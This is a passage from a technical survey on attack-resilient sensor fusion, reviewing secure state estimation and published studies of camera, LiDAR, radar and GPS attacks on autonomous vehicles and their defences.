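Pajic, Weimer and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyberphysical Systems*, bound the error in the state estimate at every step. They assume that the noise never exceeds a known limit, and they count inaccuracies in the model and in the timing of readings as noise. The bound is finite whatever the attacker does, and it grows in proportion to the noise limit.

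The bound may still be large, because some states are hard to determine even from readings that no one has tampered with. If an estimator calculates speed from two positions measured 0.1 seconds apart, and each position may be off by up to 0.5 cm, the speed may be off by up to 10 cm per second.

### Tests on vehicles

Pajic and colleagues built their estimator into the cruise control of the LandShark, the ground robot on which Ivanov and colleagues had tested interval fusion. This version uses two wheel encoders and a GPS receiver, and it tolerates false readings from one of them. Every 20 milliseconds, the estimator looks for the fewest sensors it can disregard so that one state fits the readings from all the others within their tolerances. The tolerances are 0.1 m/s for each encoder and 0.4 m/s for the GPS receiver, whose readings could be up to 125 milliseconds off schedule. Pajic and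 colleagues calculated from these figures that the speed estimate can be wrong by at most 0.72 m/s.

The robot drove over tiles and grass with a target speed of 1 m/s while each sensor in turn was made to report false speeds, mostly 4 m/s. It still reached and held its target speed. When a simple estimator replaced the secure estimator for about five seconds, false readings from a single sensor kept the robot off its target speed.

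The guarantee is much weaker than this performance, since it allows an error of 0.72 m/s at a target speed of 1 m/s. In simulations of other systems under random attacks, the errors were also at most about a fifth of the calculated bounds. But for small systems, with one to three quantities in the state, Pajic and colleagues constructed attacks that reached the bound exactly, so a designer can't count on errors staying as small as they were in the tests.

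The guarantee also covers only speed, which all three sensors reveal. Wheel encoders give position only relative to a known starting point, so the robot's position depends on the GPS receiver, much as it did in the example with one position sensor. Pajic and colleagues acknowledge having no direct proof that an attacker will corrupt at most one sensor. They offer indirect support: separate software components handle the sensors, which makes it harder to hack several at once. That separation does not protect against a physical signal that reaches more than one sensor.

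*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* treats a simpler case, in which several sensors on a car all measure the distance to the car ahead. Here the 2s condition reduces to counting sensors, and the distance can be recovered if and only if fewer than half of them give false readings. The method picks the group of n − s sensors whose readings are closest to their average, and uses that average as its estimate.

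The estimate is off by at most three times the largest noise in any honest sensor. If all the sensors in a group are honest, every reading is within twice that noise of the group's average. The chosen group fits at least as closely, so its readings are within the same limit. At least one of its sensors is honest, and that sensor's reading differs from the true distance by no more than that noise.

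Because the method uses only the current readings, it allows the set of attacked sensors to change from moment to moment, which the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues does not. The paper assumes that fewer than half of the sensors are attacked, partly because a narrow laser beam may reach only one sensor at a time. It tests the method in simulations of cars driving in a line.

### Beyond linear systems and unique answers

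A robot arm is not a linear system, because the effect of turning one joint depends on the angles of the others. But Mishra and colleagues point out that the argument for 2s holds for any system without noise, linear or not, provided sparse observability means that the readings still determine the state after any k sensors are removed. For nonlinear systems in general, there is still no practical way to calculate the state and no bound on the error under noise.

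Methods exist for some classes of nonlinear systems. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the solver-based search to differentially flat systems, whose state and inputs can be calculated from certain outputs and how they change over time. In simulation, the method let a quadrotor drone, which is one such system, fly between waypoints despite false sensor readings. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) defines sparse observability for a broader class, assuming that some procedure can calculate the state from recent commands and readings. Designers can check for sparse observability before the system runs. For an arm with cameras, they would also need a model of what each camera reports in each state, which an end-to-end policy does not provide.

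According to *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), if a system falls short of the 2s condition but is still s-sparse observable, its sensor readings leave a finite number of possible states. This is because each of the finitely many groups of n − s sensors fits at most one state. For example, with two position sensors and one speed sensor on the line, the object started at either 10 cm or 30 cm, and a controller could choose an action that is safe in both cases.

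*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports exact recovery with half or more of the sensors corrupted, under certain conditions. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst attack. If three of five position sensors give false readings that follow three unrelated paths, the two uncorrupted sensors are the only pair that agrees. A common-cause failure can make the false readings agree, which removes this advantage.

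## Objects that fool a car's camera and LiDAR at once

Interval fusion and secure state estimation both require that an attacker corrupt only a minority of the sensors. Self-driving cars are a good test of that condition because their sensors work on different physical principles, so fooling them at the same time should be hard.

### How a car combines its sensors

LiDAR measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its reflection. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away. Sweeping the pulses across the scene produces a point cloud, a set of points in space where the light hit something. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) explain in *Navigating Threats* that LiDAR does not measure colour but complements a camera by adding depth to the colour and texture the camera records.

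Developers combine camera and LiDAR data in three main ways. In decision-level fusion, one neural network detects objects in the camera image, another detects them in the point cloud, and a further step merges the results. The open-source driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI merge them with hand-written rules. In feature-level fusion, a single network merges intermediate results from both sensors before detecting objects. In a cascaded system, a camera network selects regions of the image, and a LiDAR network searches only those regions.

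With only two sensors, the attack budget is zero. A car can still protect itself against missed obstacles by treating an object as real whenever either network reports it. An attacker then has to fool both networks to hide an object. But one false detection makes the car brake unnecessarily, just as Marzullo's relief valve sometimes opens when it doesn't need to. A cascaded system lacks this protection because its LiDAR network searches only where the camera network found something.

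Before 2021, many researchers regarded fusion as a general defence because the attacks they knew affected one sensor at a time. For example, a sticker changes the colours of a road sign but hardly changes its shape, so the LiDAR readings stay almost the same.

### One object, two missed detections

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that a single object can fool both sensors. They tested specially shaped traffic cones, benches and toy cars against four combinations of camera and LiDAR networks from Apollo and Autoware.AI. For each type of object, they digitally inserted the altered version into 100 recorded road scenes in which the networks always detected the ordinary version. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for merging their outputs could have recovered it. The success rate was 100% for cones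 and benches and 91% to 97% for toy cars.

In the physical tests, the team could test only the LiDAR on a real vehicle. Its network detected an ordinary 75 cm box in 84 of 99 frames and the adversarial one in 1 of 108. To test both sensors, they built a model road at about one-seventh scale. There, the system missed the adversarial cone at 18 of 20 positions and an ordinary cone at one. With an older LiDAR network, it missed the adversarial cone at 17 positions and the ordinary cone at four, so less of that result can be attributed to the attack.

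In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo at 30 km/h hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs, but stopped in time for an ordinary cone in all 100. The camera and LiDAR networks both missed the adversarial cone in every frame, which makes this a common-cause failure in the strict sense. The simulated sensors worked correctly. The LiDAR recorded reflections from the cone's surface, but its network did not recognise an obstacle in the points. To apply the theorems here, a designer therefore has to count each sensor and its network as one component that can fail.

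For cost and safety reasons, Cao and colleagues did not run the whole attack on a real self-driving car. They tested only rule-based fusion.

### When the camera overrides the LiDAR

Two other papers from 2021 tested systems in which the camera and LiDAR data interact more closely. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks on a feature-level system using KITTI, a public set of recorded drives, and XENITH, a larger set from North American cities. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks on a cascaded system, Frustum-PointNet, and a feature-level one, EPNet, using KITTI. In both papers, the researchers digitally placed an object on a car to try to hide the car from the system. They also attacked one sensor's data at a time.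 The table shows the share of previously detected cars that each system missed under attack.

| Target of the attack | Tu and colleagues, KITTI | Tu and colleagues, XENITH | Abdelfattah and colleagues, cascaded | Abdelfattah and colleagues, feature-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random or plain object) | 5.7% | 5.1% | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| LiDAR only | 8.0% | 9.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Camera only | 26.1% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 48.6% |
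| Both | 32.8% | 43.2% | 55.6% | 63.2% |

Both papers trace most of the failures to the image. On XENITH, attacking the camera data alone worked almost as well as attacking the camera and LiDAR data together. In the feature-level systems, LiDAR data that the attack had not targeted did little to correct the error. Unlike the simulated crashes with Apollo, these results show that a network can fail because it does not fall back on the sensor that is still reliable.

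Adding a sensor can make a system more vulnerable to attack. Tu and colleagues compared their camera-and-LiDAR system with one that used LiDAR alone. An earlier attack on LiDAR made the LiDAR-only system miss 23.8% of the cars in XENITH. With a camera added, attacking only the LiDAR data hid 9.5% of the cars, but attacking both sensors hid 43.2%.

A plain grey sphere already made the cascaded system miss 24.4% of the cars, so the adversarial design accounts for only part of the 55.6%. Both papers also count a car as detected only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds 0.7, so a slightly misplaced box can count as a miss. Under a looser threshold, the cascaded system still found many of the cars counted as missed.

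Tu and colleagues' object also made the system report cars that did not exist, some of them far away. One reason is that a camera takes its picture in an instant, while a LiDAR sensor records its points over a full sweep. If the car moves during the sweep, the system may match a pixel with a LiDAR point from a different object. The system can then produce a false result even when both sensors are accurate, because both depend on the same alignment step.

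### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar, which locates objects by reflected radio waves, but warned that a suitable object might affect it too. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, using a real car with a camera, LiDAR and radar. They drove it towards another car in two scenes. Without an attack, the LiDAR system detected the other car in 97% of frames, the camera system in 99% and the radar system in all. With two small adversarial objects in the scene, the rates fell to 4%, 7% and zero. The combined system missed the car in 90% of frames, even when a detection by any one sensor counted.

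Engineers cannot estimate how often these systems will fail together by simply multiplying their failure rates. Without an attack, the LiDAR system missed 3% of frames and the camera system 1%. If those misses were independent, both systems would miss the same frame about three times in 10,000. The adversarial objects made all three systems fail together in nine frames out of ten.

Zhu and colleagues fed the detections into Apollo's planning software. Apollo stopped 8 metres short of the other car when the objects were absent, but drove into it in both scenes when they were present. The system occasionally detected the other car at close range, but Apollo ignores detections that do not repeat within a short time. This filter keeps random false alarms from making the car brake constantly, but it also discards the few correct detections made during an attack.

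The radar software did not use a neural network, so the problem is not limited to learned models. Zhu and colleagues also attacked six feature-level and cascaded systems, using recorded scenes with simulated radar signals. Each system used two or three of the sensor types. All six detected every target car before the attack, but at most 10% of them afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each system relies on each sensor. In one cascaded system with a camera and radar, the radar accounted for 99% of the attack's effect on the final result. In Weighted Box Fusion, a decision-level method, the shares were 37% for LiDAR, 35% for the camera and 28% for radar. A balanced system like this should better withstand an attack on one sensor, but they note that an attacker can still defeat it by corrupting all three.

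### Why one object can use up the whole attack budget

Zhu and colleagues' objects corrupted all three sensors, exceeding the attack budget of one. Adding sensors of the same kinds would raise the budget, but an object in view of all of them may still corrupt every one.

The guarantee depends on how many sensors a single cause can corrupt. Suppose a car measures a distance with two cameras, one LiDAR sensor and two radars, and an object can fool cameras and LiDAR but not radar. The object corrupts three of the five sensors, one more than the guarantee tolerates. If the designer replaces one camera with a third radar, the same object corrupts only two of the five sensors, and the guarantee holds again. But the designer has to know that the object cannot affect radar, which no theorem about counting sensors can establish.

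Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) go further in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, and argue that attackers exploit redundancy itself. For missed objects, this is only partly true. A car with just one of Apollo's two networks would also have hit Cao and colleagues' cone, so the second sensor didn't help, but it did no harm. The comparison on XENITH does support their claim, because the added camera gave the attacker an easier target.

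### How much harder these objects are to make

A defender can reply that such an object must be possible to manufacture, affect each sensor in a way that is consistent with a single real shape, and keep working as the car approaches. *SABER (2025)*, a paper on attacks against camera-based systems, criticises earlier camera-LiDAR objects as invasive, because they change the shape of the car they hide, and as limited to a single view.

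All of the cones that Cao and colleagues designed escaped detection, compared with only 8% of the cones whose shape they changed at random by a similar amount. An ordinary damaged cone is therefore unlikely to cause the failure by accident. Attackers also do better when they know the target. Objects that Cao and colleagues made for one combination of networks worked against the others about 75% of the time. Tu and colleagues' objects lost more of their effect on a different dataset. An object made for XENITH hid 43.2% of the cars there but only 12.6% of those in KITTI.

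Adding radar made attacks even harder. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier type of object, designed to fool only cameras and LiDAR, in 100 recorded scenes. The camera system detected the target car in 1% of the scenes and the LiDAR system in 51%, but the radar system detected it in all of them, so the attack never succeeded. Their own objects succeeded in 94% of scenes, but in only 1% when they chose part of the design at random.

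This evidence shows that adding a different kind of sensor can stop existing attacks and make new ones harder to create. It does not guarantee protection, because an attack budget limits the number of corrupted sensors, not the attacker's effort. Radar completely stopped the earlier object, but the same paper presented another object that defeated the radar.

### Newer fusion models

*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Cao and colleagues' 2021 attack still works on two more recent feature-level systems, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. The tests digitally inserted traffic cones into nuScenes, another public set of recorded drives. An attack succeeded if it lowered the system's confidence that a cone was there from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. The paper's version of the 2021 attack succeeded 72.5% of the time against DeepInteraction but only 3% of the time against BEVFusion.

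The 3% probably reflects the limits of one attack, which Cui and colleagues had also adapted so that a single object had to work in every scene. It does not show that BEVFusion is safe. Cui and colleagues' new attack succeeded against BEVFusion in 80.7% of cases and against DeepInteraction in all of them, and Zhu and colleagues had already reduced BEVFusion's detection rate for cars from 100% to 8%. However, BEVFusion's average confidence for the ordinary cone was only 0.44, so a moderate drop was enough to count as a success.

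Cui and colleagues then gave each system adversarial data from one sensor and normal data from the other. When they altered only the camera data, DeepInteraction's average confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.05, although the LiDAR data still showed an ordinary cone. BEVFusion depended more on LiDAR. Its confidence fell to 0.37 when they altered the camera data and to 0.24 when they altered the LiDAR data. Zhu and colleagues had also found that BEVFusion relies mainly on LiDAR. Two systems with the same kinds of sensors can thus have different weak points.

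Earlier observations offer limited protection. Cui and colleagues tested BEVFormer, a camera-only system that also uses information from previous frames. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases when only the current frame showed the adversarial cone and previous frames showed an ordinary one, and in 86% when every frame showed the adversarial cone. An object that stays in the scene corrupts the system's memory as well as its current view, so past and present readings can also be wrong for the same reason.

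All of these tests were digital, and Cui and colleagues leave trials with real sensors to future work. Most of the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed also used recorded data or simulations, and only some included physical tests. The real-car experiment by Zhu and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence about physical attacks than the higher success rates on newer models, but it used a research vehicle, not one in commercial service.

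### Training the networks to resist

Several of these papers also tried to make the networks harder to fool. Tu and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples. On XENITH, this training cut the share of attacks that caused a missed car or a false detection from 49.8% to 15.0%. Adding layers that filter noise from the image features lowered the share to 10.8%, and accuracy on normal scenes fell by less than one percentage point.

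With both measures, attacks that hid a car fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, but attacks that produced a false detection fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Training did not repair the faulty matching between pixels and LiDAR points. Tu and colleagues warn that a network trained against one kind of attack may not resist another.

Other defences achieved less. The best one that Cao and colleagues tested, which smooths the input data, reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without harming normal detection, but they did not test it against an adaptive attacker. Zhu and colleagues retrained their three-sensor system to depend less on the features their attack exploits, but about half of the attacks still succeeded. Khan and colleagues found defences designed for several sensors in only 16 of the 48 studies. They add that papers recommending fusion as a defence often do not test whether it would stop the attack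 they describe.

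## Attacks on one sensor that corrupt a vehicle's combined estimate

Developers combine sensors on the assumption that, as Guesmi and Shafique put it, at least one will usually be reliable. An object that fools every sensor breaks that assumption. But a car can also make mistakes while one sensor still reports correctly, because the result depends on the fusion rule, the procedure that combines the readings. With only two sensors, no rule can always correct a false reading, but a good one can limit its effect or raise an alarm.

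### When the camera cannot contradict a false distance

A single camera image shows a car's direction precisely but gives little information about its distance. Suppose an image shows a car straight ahead that could be anywhere from 10 to 100 metres away. If the car is actually 25 metres away and the LiDAR falsely reports 32 metres, the two sensors still agree.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested attacks on eight perception algorithms, three that use only LiDAR and five that combine it with a camera. The attacker could add false LiDAR data but could not affect the camera and did not know how the algorithms worked. They simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven of the algorithms using KITTI recordings, and tested the eighth, Apollo, in a driving simulator.

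Fusion helped against simple attacks. When the false LiDAR data was unrelated to the camera image, three of the four fusion algorithms tested on KITTI generally reported a false object in fewer than 5% of cases. The fourth, EPNet, did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections on KITTI were false even without an attack.

This protection disappeared once the false data was consistent with a real car in the image. For nearly every real car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one version of the attack made each of the seven algorithms report a nonexistent car. At 35 metres, some version also hid about half of the real cars from every algorithm except EPNet. These figures count a car as vulnerable if any version worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

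Self-driving cars track objects over time and ignore those that move implausibly, so one false detection need not affect the driving. Hallyburton and colleagues built a tracker that does this. In a simulated intersection scene, it accepted eight of ten false detections and predicted a collision that would not have happened. The self-driving software Apollo, given altered data from the simulator, braked hard for an object that did not exist. The team also produced the false readings on a real LiDAR sensor, but only while the sensor stood still.

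These systems are vulnerable because they treat a reading as confirmed when no other sensor contradicts it. Given the same readings, [10, 100] metres from the camera and [31.5, 32.5] from the LiDAR, interval fusion outputs [10, 100] if the designer allows for one false sensor. That range is too wide to drive by, but it contains the true distance and shows that only one sensor supports the precise figure. To get a useful result despite one false distance, the car needs three sensors that each measure distance well.

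### When a network mixes the sensors before comparing them

Feature-level fusion merges features, numbers that the network has calculated from each sensor's data. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, explain the risk with a small model that has two image features, a₁ and a₂, and three LiDAR features, b₁ to b₃. Each combined feature cᵢ is a weighted sum of all five:

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃

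If an attack on the camera changes the feature a₁ by Δ, the combined feature cᵢ changes by wᵢ₁Δ, where wᵢ₁ is the weight of a₁ in cᵢ. The error enters every combined feature for which this weight is not zero, even though all the LiDAR features are correct. Later layers receive only the combined features, so they have no separate LiDAR result to use instead.

A plain average has the same flaw. If three sensors report a distance as 25, 25.4 and 60 metres, the average is 36.8 metres, and if the false reading rises to 600, the average rises to 216.8. The middle reading is 25.4 metres in both cases, and one false sensor can't move it outside the range of the two correct readings. A network's output can't grow without limit as an average can, because pixel values have a maximum and later layers may dampen a change. But the size of the possible error still depends on the weights the network learned.

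Cheng and colleagues tested six camera-LiDAR systems on nuScenes recordings, using adversarial patches that altered only the camera images. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the system. A patch on a target car lowered the systems' average confidence that the car was there from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 required for a detection. Confidence in BEVFormer, which has no LiDAR, fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so the correct LiDAR data made only a modest difference.

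The table compares these results with what the camera contributes in normal use, for the five systems whose developers reported both figures. Accuracy here is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a system finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

| System | Accuracy with LiDAR only | Accuracy with LiDAR and camera | Confidence in target car, no attack | Confidence in target car, camera attacked |
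|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| BEVFusion (PKU) | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.894 | 0.189 |

DeepInteraction gains only 0.007 in accuracy from its camera, yet an attack on the camera alone hid the car. A LiDAR-only version would have been slightly less accurate but immune to this attack. How much a sensor adds to normal accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how much harm its errors can cause.

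A patch on the road, away from any object, affected only the two BEVFusion systems. In the test scene, it cut one system's accuracy from 0.824 to 0.353 and the other's from 0.886 to 0.553. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the network that processes the images. Both BEVFusion systems use a transformer, in which distant parts of an image can influence each other, while DeepInteraction, UVTR and TransFusion use ResNet, whose individual steps combine only nearby pixels. When the team retrained the MIT version of BEVFusion with ResNet, its sensitive areas were more concentrated on objects, so they recommend ResNet. ResNet limits where a patch can work, but the systems that already used it still failed to detect the car when the patch was on the car itself.

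The test images came from the same two drives that the team had used to prepare the patches, so the results are weak evidence that the attack would work elsewhere. In a partly physical test, the team photographed three people near a printed patch and paired the photos with LiDAR data from nuScenes. The average confidence that a person was there fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The team did not test a complete car.

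### When a filter discards the correct sensor

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found a similar failure in Apollo's positioning system, which combines its sensors by a classical method rather than a learned model. A Kalman filter merges a position estimate from GPS, another from matching LiDAR scans to a detailed map, and motion-sensor measurements of acceleration and rotation. This method is common. Of 18 papers on multi-sensor positioning that appeared at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, 14 used a Kalman filter.

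In one dimension, the filter corrects its predicted position with each new reading as follows:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the filter's own prediction, and R is the variance stated for the reading. If P is 0.01 and R is 0.03 square metres, K is 0.25, so a reading that is 30 cm off moves the estimate by 7.5 cm. If P rises to 0.09, K is 0.75 and the same reading moves the estimate by 22.5 cm.

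A common outlier test flags a reading as bad if its squared distance from the prediction, divided by P + R, exceeds 3.841. In the example, the test accepts readings up to 39 cm from the prediction when P is 0.01 and up to 68 cm when P is 0.09. A less certain filter therefore tolerates larger errors, in addition to giving a false reading more weight.

Combining GPS with LiDAR usually limits the effect of false GPS positions. In simulated data without noise, the most damaging false positions Shen and colleagues could find moved the estimate by less than 8 cm, because correct LiDAR positions kept pulling it back. In a recorded drive with ordinary sensor noise, the estimate also stayed within safe limits most of the time, but in 14% of the periods they analysed, the error could exceed two metres. The false GPS positions had moved the estimate so far that the correct LiDAR positions failed the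 outlier test, and from then on the filter followed GPS and rejected the LiDAR positions.

Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. They found it occurs mainly when the filter and the LiDAR positioning both have low confidence, which ordinary noise can cause. The test meant to remove a false sensor then removes the correct one. An attacker has to corrupt two sensors to achieve this in interval fusion with three sensors.

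They then tested an attack on six recorded drives. On a local road, an error of about 0.9 metres is enough to take the car off the road, and 2.4 metres puts it in the opposite lane. With the settings that worked best on each drive, an attack that could last two minutes took the car off the road in at least 97% of cases on every drive and into the wrong lane in at least 91.3%. With settings chosen on other drives, the rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%.

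The recordings of five of the six drives lacked the map that LiDAR positioning needs, so Shen and colleagues used the car's true position in place of the LiDAR estimate. The failure occurred even when the second sensor had no error. In a simulator, a car running the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another. The team did not test a real car, and Apollo was the only production-grade system available to them. Two general-purpose robot filters did worse. On one drive, random false positions alone caused an off-road error in more than 95% of cases.

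A Kalman filter is designed for random errors of a known size. It uses each sensor's stated uncertainty without checking it, and in the attack Shen and colleagues modelled, false positions have the same stated uncertainty as real ones. The method of Mishra and colleagues also uses Kalman filters, but it assumes a limit on how many sensors may be wrong, which a Kalman filter alone does not.

That approach could not have corrected Apollo's position either. Like the earlier example with two position sensors and one speed sensor, Apollo has too few sources of position to identify a false one, and a correction would have required a third. A fault limit could still have raised an alarm if the error was larger than noise could cause.

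### Checking sensors against each other and over time

Several defences look for signs that a LiDAR detection is false. CARLO rejects an object if many laser pulses seem to pass through it. Shadow-Catcher examines the area behind an object, where a solid body should block the laser and leave a gap in the data. SVF changes the network so that it also takes into account how well each point fits the view from the car. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt all three because the original code was not available, and tested them against false data that fitted the camera image.

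CARLO stopped fewer than 1% of the attacks on the four fusion algorithms. SVF stopped about 10% of the attacks on the one LiDAR-only algorithm it was tested with. Shadow-Catcher stopped between 10% and 42% of the attacks on the fusion algorithms, but it also rejected between 64% and 97% of the real objects, which makes it unusable on a road. Shadow-Catcher's designers had reported better results against simpler attacks. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the fact that the original tests used true object positions, which a moving car would not have.

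Attackers could also use certain false LiDAR data to make CARLO reject real cars, with success rates above 40% for cars 50 metres away. A check that can delete detections can hide a real obstacle, so it is safer to keep doubtful detections and slow the vehicle down.

A defence called LIFE compares camera and LiDAR data directly. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test it, but they argue that it would miss their attack, which falsifies distance. LIFE makes most of its comparisons in the flat camera image, where false and real distances look alike. It can also measure distance with its two cameras, but it checks those measurements only at scattered points.

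Shen and colleagues suggest checking the car's estimated position against a camera that detects lane markings, since their attack makes the car leave its lane. Many cars already have such cameras, but the version of Apollo they examined used lane detection only to calibrate its camera. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) also considers lane detection as a defence. The check has to allow for intended lane changes and worn markings, and other researchers have shown that physical changes to a road can mislead lane detection too.

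Detection alone may not keep the car safe. A car that detects an error in its position but cannot correct it may stop in the middle of a motorway because it cannot find the hard shoulder. Shen and colleagues warn that using the camera to correct the position would also be sensor fusion, with the same weakness. That is true if the camera's estimate goes into the same kind of filter, but not if the car takes the median of three estimates of its sideways position. The camera's estimate would have to be accurate enough for this, and it would help less with the car's position along the road, because there are few markings to measure that from.

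A different approach is to weight data by how trustworthy its source appears. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) does this for networks of many participants, such as the sensors of a smart city, by updating an estimate of each participant's trustworthiness as new data arrive. In the CARLA driving simulator, the method maintained a reliable picture of the surroundings while some participants were under attack. Unlike Apollo's filter, it does not accept a source's stated confidence without checking it. However, unlike a limit on the number of false sensors, a probability of being trustworthy does not bound the worst possible error.

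Checks that look only for disagreement between sensors also fail when an attacker makes the false data agree. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, altered camera and LiDAR data so that both indicated the same nonexistent object, and deceived a perception model in 85.5% of cases across 400 KITTI scenes. They reproduced the effects of an attack in recorded data and did not attack real sensors.

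## What end-to-end learning does to the guarantees

The driving systems that failed these tests still estimate positions and distances before they plan a movement, so an engineer can inspect those estimates and change the rule that combines them. An end-to-end policy has no separate estimation step to inspect or change. Interval fusion and secure state estimation both depend on assumptions about what the sensors measure and how a program combines their readings. A network that reads all the sensors at once affects each assumption differently.

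### What becomes of the assumptions

Two cameras that both see a bowl measure the same quantity, as interval fusion requires. But an end-to-end policy does not have to estimate the bowl's position from each camera, so it provides no separate estimates to compare.

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, describe the overlap between two sources with a linear model:

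y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

Here y is the quantity the network should predict. Only the first source supplies z₁, only the second supplies z₂, and both supply z₃. For instance, a camera and a LiDAR sensor may both detect an object, while only the camera records its colour. A second source can therefore protect z₃ but not z₁ or z₂. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) makes the same point about VLA models, whose inputs can only partly replace one another.

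The guarantees also need a known limit on each unattacked sensor's error. Inside a policy, a camera image becomes a list of numbers without units, and nobody knows how far each number may be from its correct value. Even when a network estimates a position, an error limit usually holds only in situations similar to its training data.

The limit on the number of false sensors is an assumption about the attack, so it can hold for any design. In interval fusion, the designer sets this limit, f, but an end-to-end policy has no corresponding setting and does not use the limit. The limit is also harder to justify if one network processes the images from every camera, because the cameras then share that network's weaknesses.

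### Why honest data favour the average

The guarantees also depend on a rule that discounts outliers. Suppose three sensors measure a distance as 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 metres, and the last reading is false. The mean is 3.7 metres, but the median is 1.1 metres.

For readings from sensors that aren't under attack, such as 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, the mean and median are both 1.1, so training on these examples doesn't favour the median. With realistic noise, it may even favour the mean. If the three sensors' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average squared error is about 33% of a single sensor's for the mean and 45% for the median. Training a network to minimise squared error on attack-free data therefore pushes it towards averaging. A network could compute a median, since it can pick the larger or smaller of two numbers, but this training doesn't reward it for doing so.

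*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves the weakness of averaging in a different setting, where many computers train one network together. Each computer calculates a change to the network, and the system averages these changes. A single false value can reverse the direction of the average, no matter how many computers send correct ones.

Kim and Ghosh find a related problem in a model that uses two sources. The model can take a share g₁ of the common information from one source and g₂ from the other. It makes no errors on clean data with any split where g₁ + g₂ = β₃, so clean data cannot show whether the model relies on both sources or almost entirely on one.

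They propose splitting the shared information to minimise the larger of the two errors that result when only one source is noisy. For example, when β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2 and β₃ = 3, the standard least-squares solution splits the shared information equally, taking 1.5 from each source. If random noise of variance 1 affects only the first source, the expected squared error is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. If it affects only the second, the error is 2² + 1.5² = 6.25. Their method takes 2 from the first source and 1 from the second, which makes the error 5 in both cases.

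The worst case improves, but the error still grows without limit as the noise grows. The method balances the damage between the sources and does not create an attack budget.

### Training for one bad source

Kim and Ghosh applied this idea to AVOD, a network that detects cars from camera and LiDAR data. In training, they alternated clean examples with examples that had one source corrupted at a time, and adjusted the network to reduce the larger of the two errors. They tested it on KITTI, adding strong random noise to whichever source lowered accuracy more when corrupted.

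On the easiest 3D detection task, the original network's average precision fell from 76.4% on clean data to 47.4% with one noisy source. After the new training, it was 76.3% on clean data and 71.7% with one noisy source. Training with noise in both sources at once was less effective and reached 61.5%. At moderate difficulty, however, the new training lowered accuracy on clean data from 72.7% to 67.1%.

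The design of the network mattered too. The original AVOD averages the features from its two sensors. Replacing the averaging with a layer that learns which features to mix raised accuracy with one noisy source from 47.4% to 62.0%, without training on noise.

So a network can learn to cope with one bad source. But the experiments used random noise and missing lines of data, and Kim and Ghosh left attacks on deep fusion networks to future work. Noise makes an image look abnormal, while an attacker can choose a misleading image that looks normal.

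*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) trains an extra network to detect disagreement between sources. The network compares the features from k sources and returns k + 1 probabilities: one for each source being inconsistent with the rest, and one for all of them being consistent. Of these methods, it is the closest to a learned version of the median, but unlike the median, it has no proof that it will recognise inconsistencies absent from its training data. As in interval fusion, a common-cause failure in two of three sources can make the correct one look wrong.

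Other methods train a policy to handle missing inputs. *Targeted Modality Dropout* uses attention weights to find the input the network relies on most, then removes that input from some training examples so that a real robot can tolerate brief losses of vision. A missing image is much easier to handle than a false one, which is why interval fusion needs fewer sensors when the system detects every failure. A policy that tolerates a blank image may still act on an image of the wrong scene.

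### Which inputs VLA policies rely on

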